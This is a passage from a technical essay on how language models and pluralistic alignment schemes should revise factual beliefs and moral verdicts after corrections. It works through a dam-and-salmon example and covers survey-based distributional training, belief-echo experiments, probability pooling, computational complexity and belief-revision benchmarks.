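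Identifying which reasons support which verdicts would probably be the hardest part. Tether's main test used a pasted document that listed each dependency explicitly. Moral verdicts seldom come with such a list, and a language model asked to supply one might cite the villagers' consent for an approval that it had really based on lower bills. The approval would then stand if the bills turned out to be higher, but be withdrawn if the consent forms went missing.

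## Updating answers that represent several perspectives at once

After a factual correction, a system with a shared base of facts can work out each perspective's new verdict separately. A pluralistic model then has to turn those verdicts into an answer. How the answer should change depends on whether the model is meant to cover the reasonable views, answer from one of them, or match the distribution of views in a population.

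### The three modes after a correction

Suppose 40% of the townspeople hold the welfare perspective, 40% hold stewardship and 20% hold rights, and everyone draws the conclusion their perspective supports. On the earlier valuations, the stewardship group opposes the dam once the risk to the salmon passes 0.2, and the welfare group opposes it once the risk passes 0.625. The rights group approves of the dam whatever the risk to the salmon.

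| Chance that the dam destroys the salmon run | Overton: views to present | Steerable: answer to a request for stewardship | Distributional: approve / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | approval, for three different reasons | approve | 100% / 0% |
| 0.3 | approval (welfare, rights) and opposition (stewardship) | oppose | 60% / 40% |
| 0.8 | approval (rights) and opposition (welfare, stewardship) | oppose | 20% / 80% |

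An Overton answer can list the right verdicts for the wrong reasons, so a developer should check each verdict together with its reason. At a risk of 0.8, approval belongs in the range only because the villagers consented or the valley is public land. "Build it, because the salmon will probably survive" must be removed. Deleting outdated views is not enough, because corrections can also add views, as when opposition enters the range at 0.3.

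A steerable model has to recompute the view the user asked for. At 0.3, it should still approve the dam when a user asks for the welfare view, but it should explain that the decision is closer because the dam's total has fallen from 84 to 52.

For the distributional mode, Wu and Bodhwani write a population's response as a weighted sum over groups:

P(approve) = Σ w_g × P(approve | g),

where w_g is the share of people in group g. The fish survey changes what some groups conclude, but it leaves the weights alone, because nobody has changed values. At 0.3 the sum is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The groups must not overlap, so residents who combine welfare with rights would need a group of their own.

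Wu and Bodhwani also show that a model can match a population perfectly while getting every group in it wrong. Similarly, if a model changed the welfare group's verdict to oppose the dam at 0.3 and left the stewardship group's verdict in favor, it would still report 60% approval. A developer would find the mistake only by asking for each group's verdict separately.

### Surveys that record old facts

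Developers often take the target shares from opinion surveys, which record the verdicts people reached with the facts they had at the time. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, on a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question x, training minimized

−Σ P(v | x) log Q(v | x), summing over the possible answers v,

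where P is the share of respondents who gave an answer and Q is the model's probability for it. This quantity is lowest when Q equals P. The mean distance between the two was 0.22 for the original model, and 0.13 for the fine-tuned model on questions held back from training.

Suppose the town polled its residents when the estimated risk was 0.1, and all of them approved of the dam. Measured against that poll, a model that approves with probability 1 has a loss of 0. If the risk is revised to 0.8, the same values support only 20% approval, and a model that gives this answer has a loss of −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Training on the old poll would push the model back toward an approval rate that the residents' values no longer support, and testing against the old poll would count the correct answer as an error.

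An easier way to fit the shares is to adjust the model's *temperature*, which makes its probabilities flatter or sharper. As Jo points out, this cannot change the ranking of the answers. It could not turn a 60% majority for the dam into a 20% minority.

Outdated verdicts might also affect answers on other topics. Jo found that training on one topic affected answers on others, depending on how closely the topics were related. A model trained on the old poll might therefore give answers that are too favorable to other dams, including ones that no survey had covered.

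One remedy is to store each survey result with its date and the facts that respondents had. Where practical, it is better to ask about values more directly. If the town asked residents for the highest risk to the salmon they would accept, it could find the share opposed at any later risk estimate by counting the residents whose limit is below that estimate. This only helps with corrections that the survey's writers anticipated, so the town would need to ask again if someone found graves in the valley.

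### What people would conclude and what they will say

A question about the townspeople's opinion can have two correct answers. The *informed verdict* is what a group's values support given the current facts. The *predicted verdict* is what its members will say if asked. A council that wants to know whether the dam fits the town's values needs the informed verdict, and a campaign forecasting a referendum needs the predicted verdict.

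Informed opposition can differ greatly from the opposition to expect in a vote. At a risk of 0.3, informed opposition is 40%, because all the stewards should oppose the dam. But suppose only half of them hear about the survey, 80% of those believe it, and half of those who believe it change their verdict. Then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20% of the stewards oppose the dam, which is 8% of the town. The 8% figure is the better forecast of the vote, but it greatly understates the opposition that the town's values support.

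Training a distributional model on observed responses optimizes it for the predicted verdict, whether or not its developer intended that. Even for this purpose, an old survey may be unreliable, because some people hear about the revised fact and change their minds. How many do so is an empirical question. Psychologists and political scientists have studied the last step in particular, which is whether correcting a belief also changes the attitude.

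### Corrections that change beliefs but not attitudes

In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) reported three experiments in which negative political information continued to affect attitudes after a correction had discredited it, even when the correction was immediate. Thorson and Stohler (2018) describe the design of one in *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace*. Participants read an article about a political candidate that included a false claim and a correction, the claim alone, or neither. The correction eliminated belief in the claim, but people who had read both still rated the candidate lower than people who had read neither.

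Thorson's dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2013), proposes two explanations. In an *affective* echo, the accusation affects people's feelings more than the correction does. In a *cognitive* echo, a person accepts that the accusation is false but treats the fact that it was made as evidence of other bad things about the candidate. Only the affective echo is clearly an unsupported verdict. In the cognitive case, the lower rating follows from a further factual conclusion, perhaps a bad one. A system with a shared base would have to state that conclusion where someone could challenge it.

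Later experiments have found the effect often, but not always. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024), each participant saw mock social media posts about fictional candidates, some with no accusation, some with an accusation, and some with an accusation and a refutation. In both experiments (437 and 517 participants in the main analyses), participants rated candidates with refuted accusations lower than candidates who had never been accused. The standardized effects were 0.56 and 0.50 immediately afterward, and about 0.27 in both experiments within half an hour. The second experiment, a preregistered replication, also found an effect of 0.27 after two days. Forgetting the refutation does not seem to explain the lower ratings, because they also appeared for candidates whose posts the participants later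 recognized correctly.

In *Did he or didn't he*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) got weaker results with a fictional man called John. Participants read 27 statements about him, including a serious accusation, such as an affair with his best friend's wife. For some participants, a later statement retracted the accusation. The retracted accusation had a lasting effect in one of three experiments, and participants discounted it completely in the other two. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that a retracted claim may linger when it fits what people already believe. They report that Thorson's effect appeared only for candidates from a party the participant opposed, though Thorson's dissertation describes affective echoes across party lines.

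Attitudes can also move too far after a correction. In three experiments, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler found a "punishment effect" when they discredited false praise of a politician.

Real candidates are a harder test, because voters already have opinions about them. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments run during the 2016 US presidential campaign. The first had 1,203 participants from the polling company Morning Consult and 2,983 from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A control group read about birdwatching. The others read a news article in which Donald Trump suggested that crime was rising sharply. Some versions added FBI figures showing that crime had fallen over the long term, and two of these also quoted Trump's campaign chairman disputing the figures.

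The table shows the results for Trump supporters in the Morning Consult sample. Both scales run from 1 to 5, and a higher belief score means the person thought crime had risen more.

| Article | Average belief about crime | Change in Trump's favorability, compared with no correction |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's claim, no correction | 4.17 | – |
| With the FBI figures | 3.31 | −0.10 |
| With the figures and a denial | 3.62 | +0.01 |
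| With the figures, a denial and an attack on the FBI | 3.65 | −0.06 |

All three drops in belief were statistically significant, but none of the changes in favorability was. The Mechanical Turk sample showed the same pattern, although the FBI figures lowered supporters' ratings of Trump in that sample by an estimated 0.21 points. That estimate is compatible with no effect or with a fall of nearly half a point.

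The researchers began the second experiment by asking 1,546 people to watch the first presidential debate. Afterward, they showed a random half employment figures that contradicted Trump's claim about jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio. Trump supporters' beliefs became more accurate by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Five days later, those who had seen the figures were less inclined to say Trump had won the debate, but their opinion of him and their voting intentions had not measurably changed.

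In the first experiment, reading Trump's claim without a correction raised supporters' ratings of Trump by only about 0.1 points in one sample and 0.05 in the other, compared with reading about birds. The correction therefore had very little to undo, so the result does not show that these voters held on to unsupported verdicts. Someone who supported Trump for reasons other than crime is in the same position as the rights perspective after the fish survey. The experiments with fictional candidates are better evidence of unsupported verdicts, because they include a comparison with no accusation. Nyhan and colleagues tested only one false claim at a time, and a series of corrections might have had more effect.

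Attitudes to policies sometimes respond more. *Information, partisanship, and preferences in a pandemic* reports that giving people randomly chosen facts about COVID-19 changed their policy preferences by 4.7 percentage points on average, though only 36% of the tests were significant. Telling people that the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended in-person teaching raised support for it by 15 points. *Identity and inequality misperceptions, demographic determinants and efficacy of corrective measures* reports mixed results from studies of immigration and inequality. In one study, learning the true share of immigrants made attitudes toward them more favorable but didn't change policy preferences.

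I don't see how a developer could get one general discount factor from these results. The safest way to predict what stewards will say about the dam is to give the survey to a sample of them.

### When a combined answer contradicts itself

A model that gives one answer on behalf of several perspectives can face another problem even if everyone agrees on the facts and reasons perfectly. Suppose the council must decide whether to start building this year. Under all three perspectives, starting is right exactly when the expected harm to the river is acceptable and the villagers have had a fair hearing. But the standards for each condition differ between perspectives. Under the rights perspective, a fair hearing requires signed consent forms, which are missing, while under the other two the village meeting is enough.

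| | Harm acceptable? | Fair hearing? | Start building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | yes | yes | yes |
| Stewardship, at a risk of 0.1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rights | yes | no | no |
| **Majority at 0.1** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |
| Stewardship, at a risk of 0.3 | no | yes | no |
| **Majority at 0.3** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

When the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.3, only the stewardship answers change. Each perspective is still consistent, but majorities now hold that the harm is acceptable, that the hearing was fair, and that the town should not start, which together contradict the rule all three perspectives accept. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. In general, majority voting on each sentence separately can produce a contradiction only if the issues include at least three sentences that cannot all be true together, although any two of them can. Here those sentences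 are "the harm is acceptable", "the hearing was fair" and "these are not both true".

The council could vote on the two conditions and derive the decision, which gives "start", or vote only on the decision, which gives "don't start". Neither method is obviously right. An Overton answer avoids the choice by giving each perspective's verdict separately. A distributional answer can also avoid it, because there is no contradiction in two thirds accepting each condition and one third supporting the decision to start. These shares are averages of consistent yes-or-no judgments, which always obey the laws of probability. A contradiction can arise when a model turns each share into a flat yes or no.

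In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) suggest that the discursive dilemma partly explains why language models contradict themselves. One model they tried placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. A model learns from many authors, and if its confidence in each sentence follows the share of authors who assert it, it can be inconsistent even if every author is consistent.

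To test this, they simulated societies of authors who each held consistent beliefs about how to rank a set of items and described those beliefs in a simple artificial language. They then trained small models on the texts. The models' confidence roughly followed the authors' vote ratios, especially when few authors withheld judgment. The models' confidence levels contradicted each other about as often and as severely as the vote ratios did.

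Betz and Richardson also tested a remedy in which they repeatedly prompted each model with a few sentences that it tended to treat as true, had it write what followed, and trained it on the result. The models became substantially more consistent and eventually settled into a stable set of beliefs. The researchers consider it an open question whether any of this applies to models trained on ordinary language.

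Training a pluralistic model to be consistent would need care. The model could resolve the council's contradiction by changing its answer about the harm, the hearing or the decision, and consistency alone gives no reason to prefer one of these changes. Training all the perspectives toward a single consistent set of beliefs could also remove the disagreement that the model is meant to represent, so it would be safer to train within one perspective at a time.

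### Averaging probabilities before or after an update

Probabilities can cause a similar problem if the perspectives have already come to disagree about the facts, for instance because a developer stored them in separate models. Suppose one model puts the risk to the salmon at 0.2 and another puts it at 0.8, and the system averages them to get a common figure. A new fish count then comes in, with a result that is twice as likely if the dam will destroy the run as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the count doubles the odds of destruction:

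- Average, then update: the average is 0.5, and the count raises it to 0.667.
- Update, then average: the count raises 0.2 to 0.333 and 0.8 to 0.889, and their average is 0.611.

The welfare threshold of 0.625 lies between these results, so with the same evidence and values, the welfare verdict is against the dam if the system averages first and for it if the system updates first.

*Geometric pooling* removes this dependence on order. It raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results instead of adding them, and rescales the products to sum to 1. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of the two models' odds. If the models start with odds of 1/4 and 4, pooling first gives odds of 1, and updating on the count doubles them to 2. Updating first gives odds of 1/2 and 8, which also pool to 2, so the risk is 0.667 in either order.

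The reason is that Bayes' rule is multiplication too. If L is the likelihood of the evidence under some hypothesis and the weights w and 1 − w add up to 1, then

(L × p₁)^w × (L × p₂)^(1−w) = L × p₁^w × p₂^(1−w).

The same factor L factors out whether the system updates before or after pooling, but only if both models use the same likelihoods. If they assign different reliabilities to the fish count, they have no common L.

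Geometric pooling has drawbacks too. If one model gives a possibility a probability of zero, the pool does as well, even if the other model does not. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the possibilities. Suppose the salmon could die in the turbines or from warm water. The first model gives each cause a probability of 0.1, while the second gives 0.8 to the turbines and 0 to warm water. The models' total risks are still 0.2 and 0.8. Pooling only death and survival gives a risk of 0.5, but pooling survival and the two causes of death separately gives about 0.41.

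For a shared factual base, pooling is at best a way to merge models that have already drifted apart.

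## What it would mean for a neural network to satisfy the requirements

The five requirements assume a system that keeps factual sentences in one list and each perspective's principles in another. A language model has no such lists. It has *weights*, the numbers set during training, and *activations*, the numbers it computes from those weights as it processes a text. To check whether a model has revised its beliefs properly, a developer first needs a way to translate these numbers into sentences that the model believes.

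### Three definitions of belief

Under the simplest definition, the model believes s if it answers yes when asked whether the salmon will survive. Users see these answers, but a yes doesn't show how close the model came to answering no.

A second definition uses the probabilities behind the answer. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn these into a *credence*, or degree of belief. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways to agree, as(p), and all the ways to disagree, ds(p). Then

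cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose that after the question about the salmon, "yes", "sure" and similar replies have a total probability of 0.54, "no" and similar replies have 0.06, and evasions have the remaining 0.40. The credence is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9. Including evasions in the denominator would make a cautious model seem to doubt everything. The formula doesn't force the credences in p and ¬p to add up to 1, so it can reveal a model that breaks this rule. It assumes that the model answers sincerely, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it would fail for a model that can lie.

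A third definition uses a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to separate statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) cites several studies that decoded the truth of statements from activations, and others in which internal signals of correctness differed from the model's answers. A probe might therefore find a belief that doesn't show in the answers, but it might also find information that the model never uses. As Hofweber and colleagues point out, tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything about it. A developer could test whether the model uses the information by shifting the activations along the probe's direction. If the probe then classifies "the salmon will die" as true but the stewardship verdict stays the same, the probe has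 probably not found the belief that the verdict depends on.

With any of these definitions, a developer can turn the five requirements into tests:

| Requirement | What to check |
|---|---|
| Common facts | The model has the same credence in each factual sentence under every perspective. |
| Fixed principles | If the prompt states all the relevant facts, each perspective's verdict is the same before and after the correction. |
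| No unsupported verdicts | If the prompt states no facts, the verdict matches the one the model gives when the prompt spells out its current factual beliefs. |
| No needless loss | Facts and verdicts that did not depend on the corrected sentence stay the same. |
| Order independence | Asking for the perspective before or after giving the correction makes no difference. |

A model could pass under one definition and fail under another. For example, it might answer in both cases that the salmon will die, but with a credence of 0.95 under welfare and 0.55 under stewardship. Answers and credences matter more for testing a system that gives advice, and probes are more useful for finding out why a system failed.

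### Whose beliefs an edit changes

*Model editing* means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues treat model editing as a form of belief revision and ask whether language models have beliefs that can be edited.

A model may not have a single set of beliefs. It learned from text by many authors, so it may work as an *agent simulator*, which represents whichever author would have written the current text. An edit usually consists of a short prompt and a new answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no speaker or source, so it is unclear which simulated author's beliefs the edit changes. An edit about the salmon might change what the model writes in a fisheries report but not what it writes as a steward.

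On this view, a factual disagreement between perspectives might not be an error. A model that simulates stewards who missed the survey predicts the verdict they would give without it, but the common-facts requirement applies to the verdict they would give if they knew its results. A bare edit doesn't specify which verdict the model should give.

Other researchers compare language models to databases. A database doesn't aim to be consistent, so the people who maintain it are responsible for any contradictions. Training that rewards truthful answers makes both comparisons less apt, but Hase and colleagues say nobody knows by how much. Therefore, when an edit fails to spread, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its success at imitating inconsistent authors.

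Even a model with one set of beliefs may have no way to revise them when its weights change. Editing typically takes a few steps of ordinary training on the new answer. But pre-training uses a fixed body of text, and later training uses a fixed set of human ratings, so neither stage requires the model to take in new information over time. Hase and colleagues see little reason to expect a few more steps of the same kind to produce rational revision, and in their own tests, editing one fact rarely updated others that depended on it. They also cite some contrary evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during fine-tuning.

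Their argument is weaker for corrections made in the prompt. Documents often describe people who learn something and change their minds, so predicting text could teach a model to imitate revision within a single document. That ability wouldn't help when the correction is an edit to the weights, because there is no document to continue.

Degrees of belief cause a further problem, because a model can express uncertainty in two ways. It can give the words "the salmon will survive" a probability of 0.8, or it can give a probability of 1 to the words "the salmon will survive, I am 80% sure". Changing one need not change the other, and Hase and colleagues note that nobody knows which a given model uses to express its beliefs. In the dam case, raising the risk to the salmon from 0.1 to 0.3 should reverse the stewardship verdict. But if an edit changed only the token probabilities, the model could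 still write "a 10% risk" in its reasoning, and the stewardship verdict would not change. It would be safer to store "the estimated risk is 0.3" as an explicit sentence and give it to the model with every question.

The right response to a correction also depends on the model's other beliefs, as it did for the perspectives that ranked the price forecast and the fish study differently. A surprising answer after an edit might therefore follow reasonably from unusual beliefs the model already had, so a developer should measure the related beliefs before the edit.

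### Do norms of coherence apply?

A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty but not irrational. Whether an inconsistent language model is irrational, or only badly built, depends on whether norms of rationality apply to it at all. Hofweber and colleagues argue that they apply to some models:

1. A belief is a state that is supposed to be true. Imagining that you are a head chef is not a mistake if you aren't one, but believing it is.
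2. The internal states of a model trained only on text are supposed to help predict text. Even an internal model of the world would only be a means to that end, and a false one would do if it predicted better. Such states are not beliefs.
3. Further training can reward true answers, and the internal states then acquire the function of being true. Connecting a model to a camera, or choosing its training text for accuracy, might have the same effect.
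4. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so a model whose states aim at truth ought to be consistent.

For credences, the last step uses a result by the philosopher James Joyce. The *Brier score* measures inaccuracy by adding the squared differences between credences and truth values, where true is 1 and false is 0. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that the salmon will survive and 0.6 that they won't.

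| Credences in s and ¬s | Score if the salmon survive | Score if they die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

The second row is more accurate than the first whether or not the salmon survive. Joyce proved that any credences that break the laws of probability have a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every outcome. But making a model coherent does not by itself make it more accurate. The third row is also coherent, and it is far less accurate than the first if the salmon survive.

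Step 3 is the most doubtful part of the argument. Human raters reward what they believe to be true, along with answers they find helpful or well written. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the gap between truth and raters' beliefs but leave it for later work. The gap is wider for pluralistic models. Training a distributional model on survey answers rewards it for matching what a population says, whether or not it is true, which is close to the situation in step 2. By Hofweber and colleagues' reasoning, the norms might apply to a chatbot, but less clearly after a developer trained it to reproduce public opinion.

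The argument also covers less than the five requirements do. Joyce's result applies only to sentences that are true or false, and "the dam is wrong" has no agreed truth value apart from a perspective. The result therefore supports coherence among factual beliefs but gives no direct reason to withdraw an unsupported verdict. A norm of coherence also doesn't determine how beliefs should change over time. Hofweber and colleagues think that Bayesian updating does not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for them. They treat an edit as an outside change to the model, which ought to be coherent again afterward.

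That seems too strict for models that receive new information in a prompt. Hofweber and colleagues count learning from other people as a source of evidence for humans, and an agent that reads the fish survey before giving advice seems to be in a similar position. If so, the agent can respond to the survey well or badly, in addition to being coherent or incoherent afterward.

It is also hard to tell whether the norms have any effect on a model. A model that contradicts itself may not be aiming at truth, or it may have learned accurately from contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues propose distinguishing these explanations by training a model from scratch on text whose inconsistency is known. They report that the model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in its data, and take this as evidence that rational norms are effective. But step 2 predicts that a model with no beliefs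 would also learn incoherence from incoherent data. The experiment Hase and colleagues describe trained a small model only to predict text, so it cannot show what training for truth adds.

A developer can use the five requirements as a specification without settling any of this first, just as a bank can require its ledgers to balance even though ledgers have no beliefs.

### How hard revision is to compute

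Some of the requirements are impossible to meet exactly in every case in a reasonable amount of time. To show that a verdict follows from the revised facts, a system must rule out every combination of truth values in which the facts and principles hold but the verdict does not. Four basic sentences have 16 combinations, while a hundred have about 10³⁰. Clever methods avoid checking most of these, but no known method is fast for every set of sentences.

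Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. *P* contains the problems solvable in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. *NP* contains the problems where a program can check a proposed "yes" quickly, and *co-NP* contains those where it can check a proposed "no" quickly. A "no" is easy to check here, because one combination that makes the facts true and the verdict false proves it. The hardest problems in a class are called *complete* for it, and almost all researchers believe that the complete problems for NP and co-NP can't be solved in polynomial time.

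Almeida and Casals, citing work by Bernhard Nebel, describe AGM revision as generally co-NP-complete. Many specific methods are harder. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that, under most of the standard methods they examined, determining what follows after one revision is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Such problems remain hard even for a program that can get instant answers to NP questions. In *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions* (1993), they found that questions about a sequence of revisions are Π₂ᵖ-complete too. If the questions can contain negations between the steps, they become complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

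These limits apply to any computer, but transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a stricter limit when they must answer at once. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass through a transformer can compute only functions in TC⁰, if the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the functions that circuits can compute with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many simple gates, including gates that take a majority vote. A longer input can make the circuit wider but not deeper, so one pass cannot carry out a chain of dependent steps that grows with the input, unless a fixed number of layers can reach the same result another way.

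Written reasoning gives the model more steps, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that these steps add little if their number grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

The dam case and its extensions fall at different points on this scale:

| Task | One pass | Polynomially many written steps |
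|---|---|---|
| Apply p ∧ s → approve to a list of known facts | possible | possible |
| Follow if–then rules through chains of any length | not in general, on standard assumptions | possible |
| Revise arbitrary sentences and derive every verdict exactly | not in general | not in general, unless P = NP |

The middle row includes much of what a truth maintenance system does. An ordinary program can quickly trace a correction through a long chain of reasons to a verdict that depends on it, but a model that answers immediately may miss that verdict. Asking the model to write out the steps removes this limitation.

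So unless P = NP, no language model can satisfy all five requirements exactly for every factual base, even with a polynomial amount of written reasoning. But this result is about the hardest inputs as their size grows without limit. A town's factual base may be mostly a list of separate facts with short rules attached. An agent can also pass a hard problem to a logic solver, which often works well on practical cases despite the worst-case bound. Even if a transformer can perform a task in principle, it may not have learned to do so in training, so its performance on ordinary corrections has to be measured.

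Even when exact revision is possible, the amount of computation it takes matters. Hase and colleagues note that people rarely stop everything to work out all the consequences of one odd observation, and that an agent with other goals shouldn't either. A council could reasonably ask a model to check the verdicts most likely to change and mark the rest as unchecked.

### Revision postulates for trained classifiers

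For simpler networks, researchers have avoided the problem of defining belief by describing the whole input–output function as a logical formula. Schwind, Inoue and Marquis (2023), in *Editing Boolean Classifiers*, consider classifiers that take yes-or-no features and return yes or no. They ask how such a classifier should change when an expert supplies new cases that it must accept, and propose four postulates:

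| Postulate | In words | Closest AGM postulate |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The edited classifier accepts all the new cases. | K∗2 |
| P2 | If it accepted them already, nothing changes. | K∗4 |
| P3 | Only the function and the cases matter, not how anyone writes them down. | K∗6 |
| P4 | If the edited classifier also accepts some further cases, including them in the original batch would have made no difference. | K∗7 and K∗8 |

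K∗5, which requires consistency, has no counterpart for a classifier. A classifier that rejects every applicant is strict but not contradictory, unlike a belief set that rules out every possible world.

In their example, a bank's classifier grants loans to people who have a high income, own a home and have no debts. An experienced employee knows that two kinds of applicant with a low income and a repaid earlier loan should also get loans. One kind has no debts and no home, and the other has a home and debts. The four features give 16 possible profiles, and the original classifier accepts 2 of them.

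| Edit | Who gets a loan afterward | Profiles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Add only the new cases | the original group and the two new profiles | 4 |
| Forget the old rule | only the two new profiles | 2 |
| Accept everyone | everyone | 16 |
| Accept all profiles as close to the original group as the new cases are | anyone with a high income, a home or no debts | 14 |
| Generalize from what each new case shares with the nearest accepted profile | anyone who has repaid a loan and has a home or no debts | 6 |

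All five edits satisfy all four postulates. Like the AGM postulates, they permit an edit that discards almost everything. The last edit also rejects an applicant the bank used to accept, who has a high income, a home and no debts but has never repaid a loan, although nobody had questioned that decision. Coste-Marquis and Marquis defined a stricter operation, *rectification*, which changes only the decisions that the new information concerns. In this example, rectification would produce the first edit. However, a rectified classifier learns nothing about similar applicants.

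Several ordinary learning methods violate P1 because they allow for errors in their data and may still misclassify a new example after training on it. *Iterated Belief Change as Learning* (Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method that drops P1. Each example slightly changes the plausibility of similar cases, and the system accepts a sentence only after receiving it often enough. The final classifier counts the features in which a case differs from each positive example and those in which it matches each negative example, and accepts the case if the total is low enough. The order of the examples makes no difference, and both training and classification take polynomial time. On 58 datasets, the method did about as well as Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, but less well than more advanced methods. It shows that some forms of belief change take little computation,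 but in a factual base a corrected fact must take effect the first time it is received.

*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) applies the theory to neural networks during training. One small network learned to detect whether at least two of three inputs were on. At first it answered yes to all eight combinations, then to all except the one with every input off, then whenever the first or second input was on, and finally only to the correct four. Aravanis proves that a revision followed by a contraction can describe each change, and that the revision can be lexicographic if training never brings back an error it has removed. But in the proof, the sentences for these operations come from comparing the network before and after each step. A network trained on false labels could fit the same description, so the theorem does not show that training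 is a rational response to evidence.

In all this work the formula represents the classifier's rule, not its beliefs about a particular case. If somebody trained a classifier for each perspective on the dam, the formula for approval would be p ∧ s for welfare, s for stewardship and c ∨ t for rights. The fish survey would change the input for s but none of the formulas, as fixed principles requires. The edit postulates would become relevant if people who hold the rights view decided, after finding the graves, that their rule was wrong. A developer would also need separate classifiers for opposition, because "not approved" could mean either opposition or no verdict.

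A large language model doesn't neatly separate its inputs from its principles, and nobody can write down its whole function as a formula. *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (2024) covers the more realistic case where people have only partial and possibly inconsistent knowledge of how a classifier behaves. The postulates then apply to people's description of the classifier, and revising that description doesn't change the classifier.

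## Do language models carry a changed fact through to their conclusions?

A developer can change a fact for a language model by stating the correction in the conversation or by altering the model's weights. In tests of both methods, models often repeat conclusions that are no longer supported, and they also drop conclusions that still are.

Nearly all of the tested models are well behind the best models of December 2026, and there seem to be no published results of this kind for those newer models yet. The error rates are therefore more useful for knowing which mistakes to look for than for estimating how often a current system makes them.

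The tests also measure factual conclusions, such as which part of a circuit is broken, not moral verdicts. Failing them is still a bad sign for a model's verdicts, because a verdict usually depends on several factual steps followed by a value principle. If a model learns that the fish ladder doesn't work but never concludes that the salmon will die, it will apply the wrong stewardship rule. Passing is less informative, because a model could get every fact right and still keep its old approval, much like the people in the experiments on belief echoes.

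Most of the mistakes in these tests would break one of the five requirements if a model made them about the dam:

| Mistake | In the dam case | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a conclusion after its only reason has gone | The stewardship approval outlasts the fish survey. | No unsupported verdicts |
| Treating a withdrawn fact as false | The old fish study proves worthless, and the stewardship verdict becomes opposition. | No unsupported verdicts |
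| Dropping a conclusion that has another reason | The rights approval lapses when the consent forms go missing. | No needless loss |
| Letting the timing of a correction affect the answer | The verdict depends on whether the survey came before or after the first question. | Order independence |
| Applying a correction to some questions only | The salmon die in a fisheries report but survive in the stewardship answer. | Common facts |

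Fixed principles is missing from the table because few of the tests check whether a model still applies the same rule after a correction.

### Accepting a correction and limiting its effects

*Belief Revision* (Wilie et al., 2024) was an early test of about 30 language models, all now old. It gave them extra premises that could undermine an earlier conclusion. The models generally struggled to revise their conclusions, and those that were good at it often did worse when no revision was necessary.

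*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven models on 2,400 synthetic scenarios, using the AGM postulates and Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision. All seven models usually accepted the new information (success, K∗2) and avoided contradictions (consistency, K∗5). But they systematically violated inclusion, which the paper equates with minimal change, and preservation, which it equates with the stability of unrelated beliefs.

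In AGM, inclusion (K∗3) only limits what the agent may add. If the new sentence contradicts the old beliefs, the two together entail everything, so no revision can violate inclusion. On the standard definition, the models' inclusion violations were therefore unsupported conclusions drawn from news compatible with what they already believed. "Preservation" can be another name for vacuity (K∗4), as *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) notes, but *AGM-Bench* lists the two separately. Its version is closer to Parikh's axiom P, and violating it means giving up beliefs needlessly.

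The models did worse when facts were revised repeatedly. They kept information that a later message had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models did but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Both date from early 2025, and newer reasoning models may not share the problem. Still, a developer whose facts change every week should test a model on a long series of corrections, since one that handles a single correction well may not handle many.

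*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured these mistakes with puzzles for which a program can work out exactly what the model should believe after every message. In one type of puzzle, the model starts with a list of possible rules, such as "the numbers add up to more than 10", sees triples of numbers labelled yes or no, and must say which rules still fit. In the other, it uses instrument readings to narrow down the possible faults in a circuit. A new message may repeat known evidence, correct an earlier item or add something irrelevant. A correction can bring back a rule that the model had eliminated, so the model can't rely only on eliminating options.

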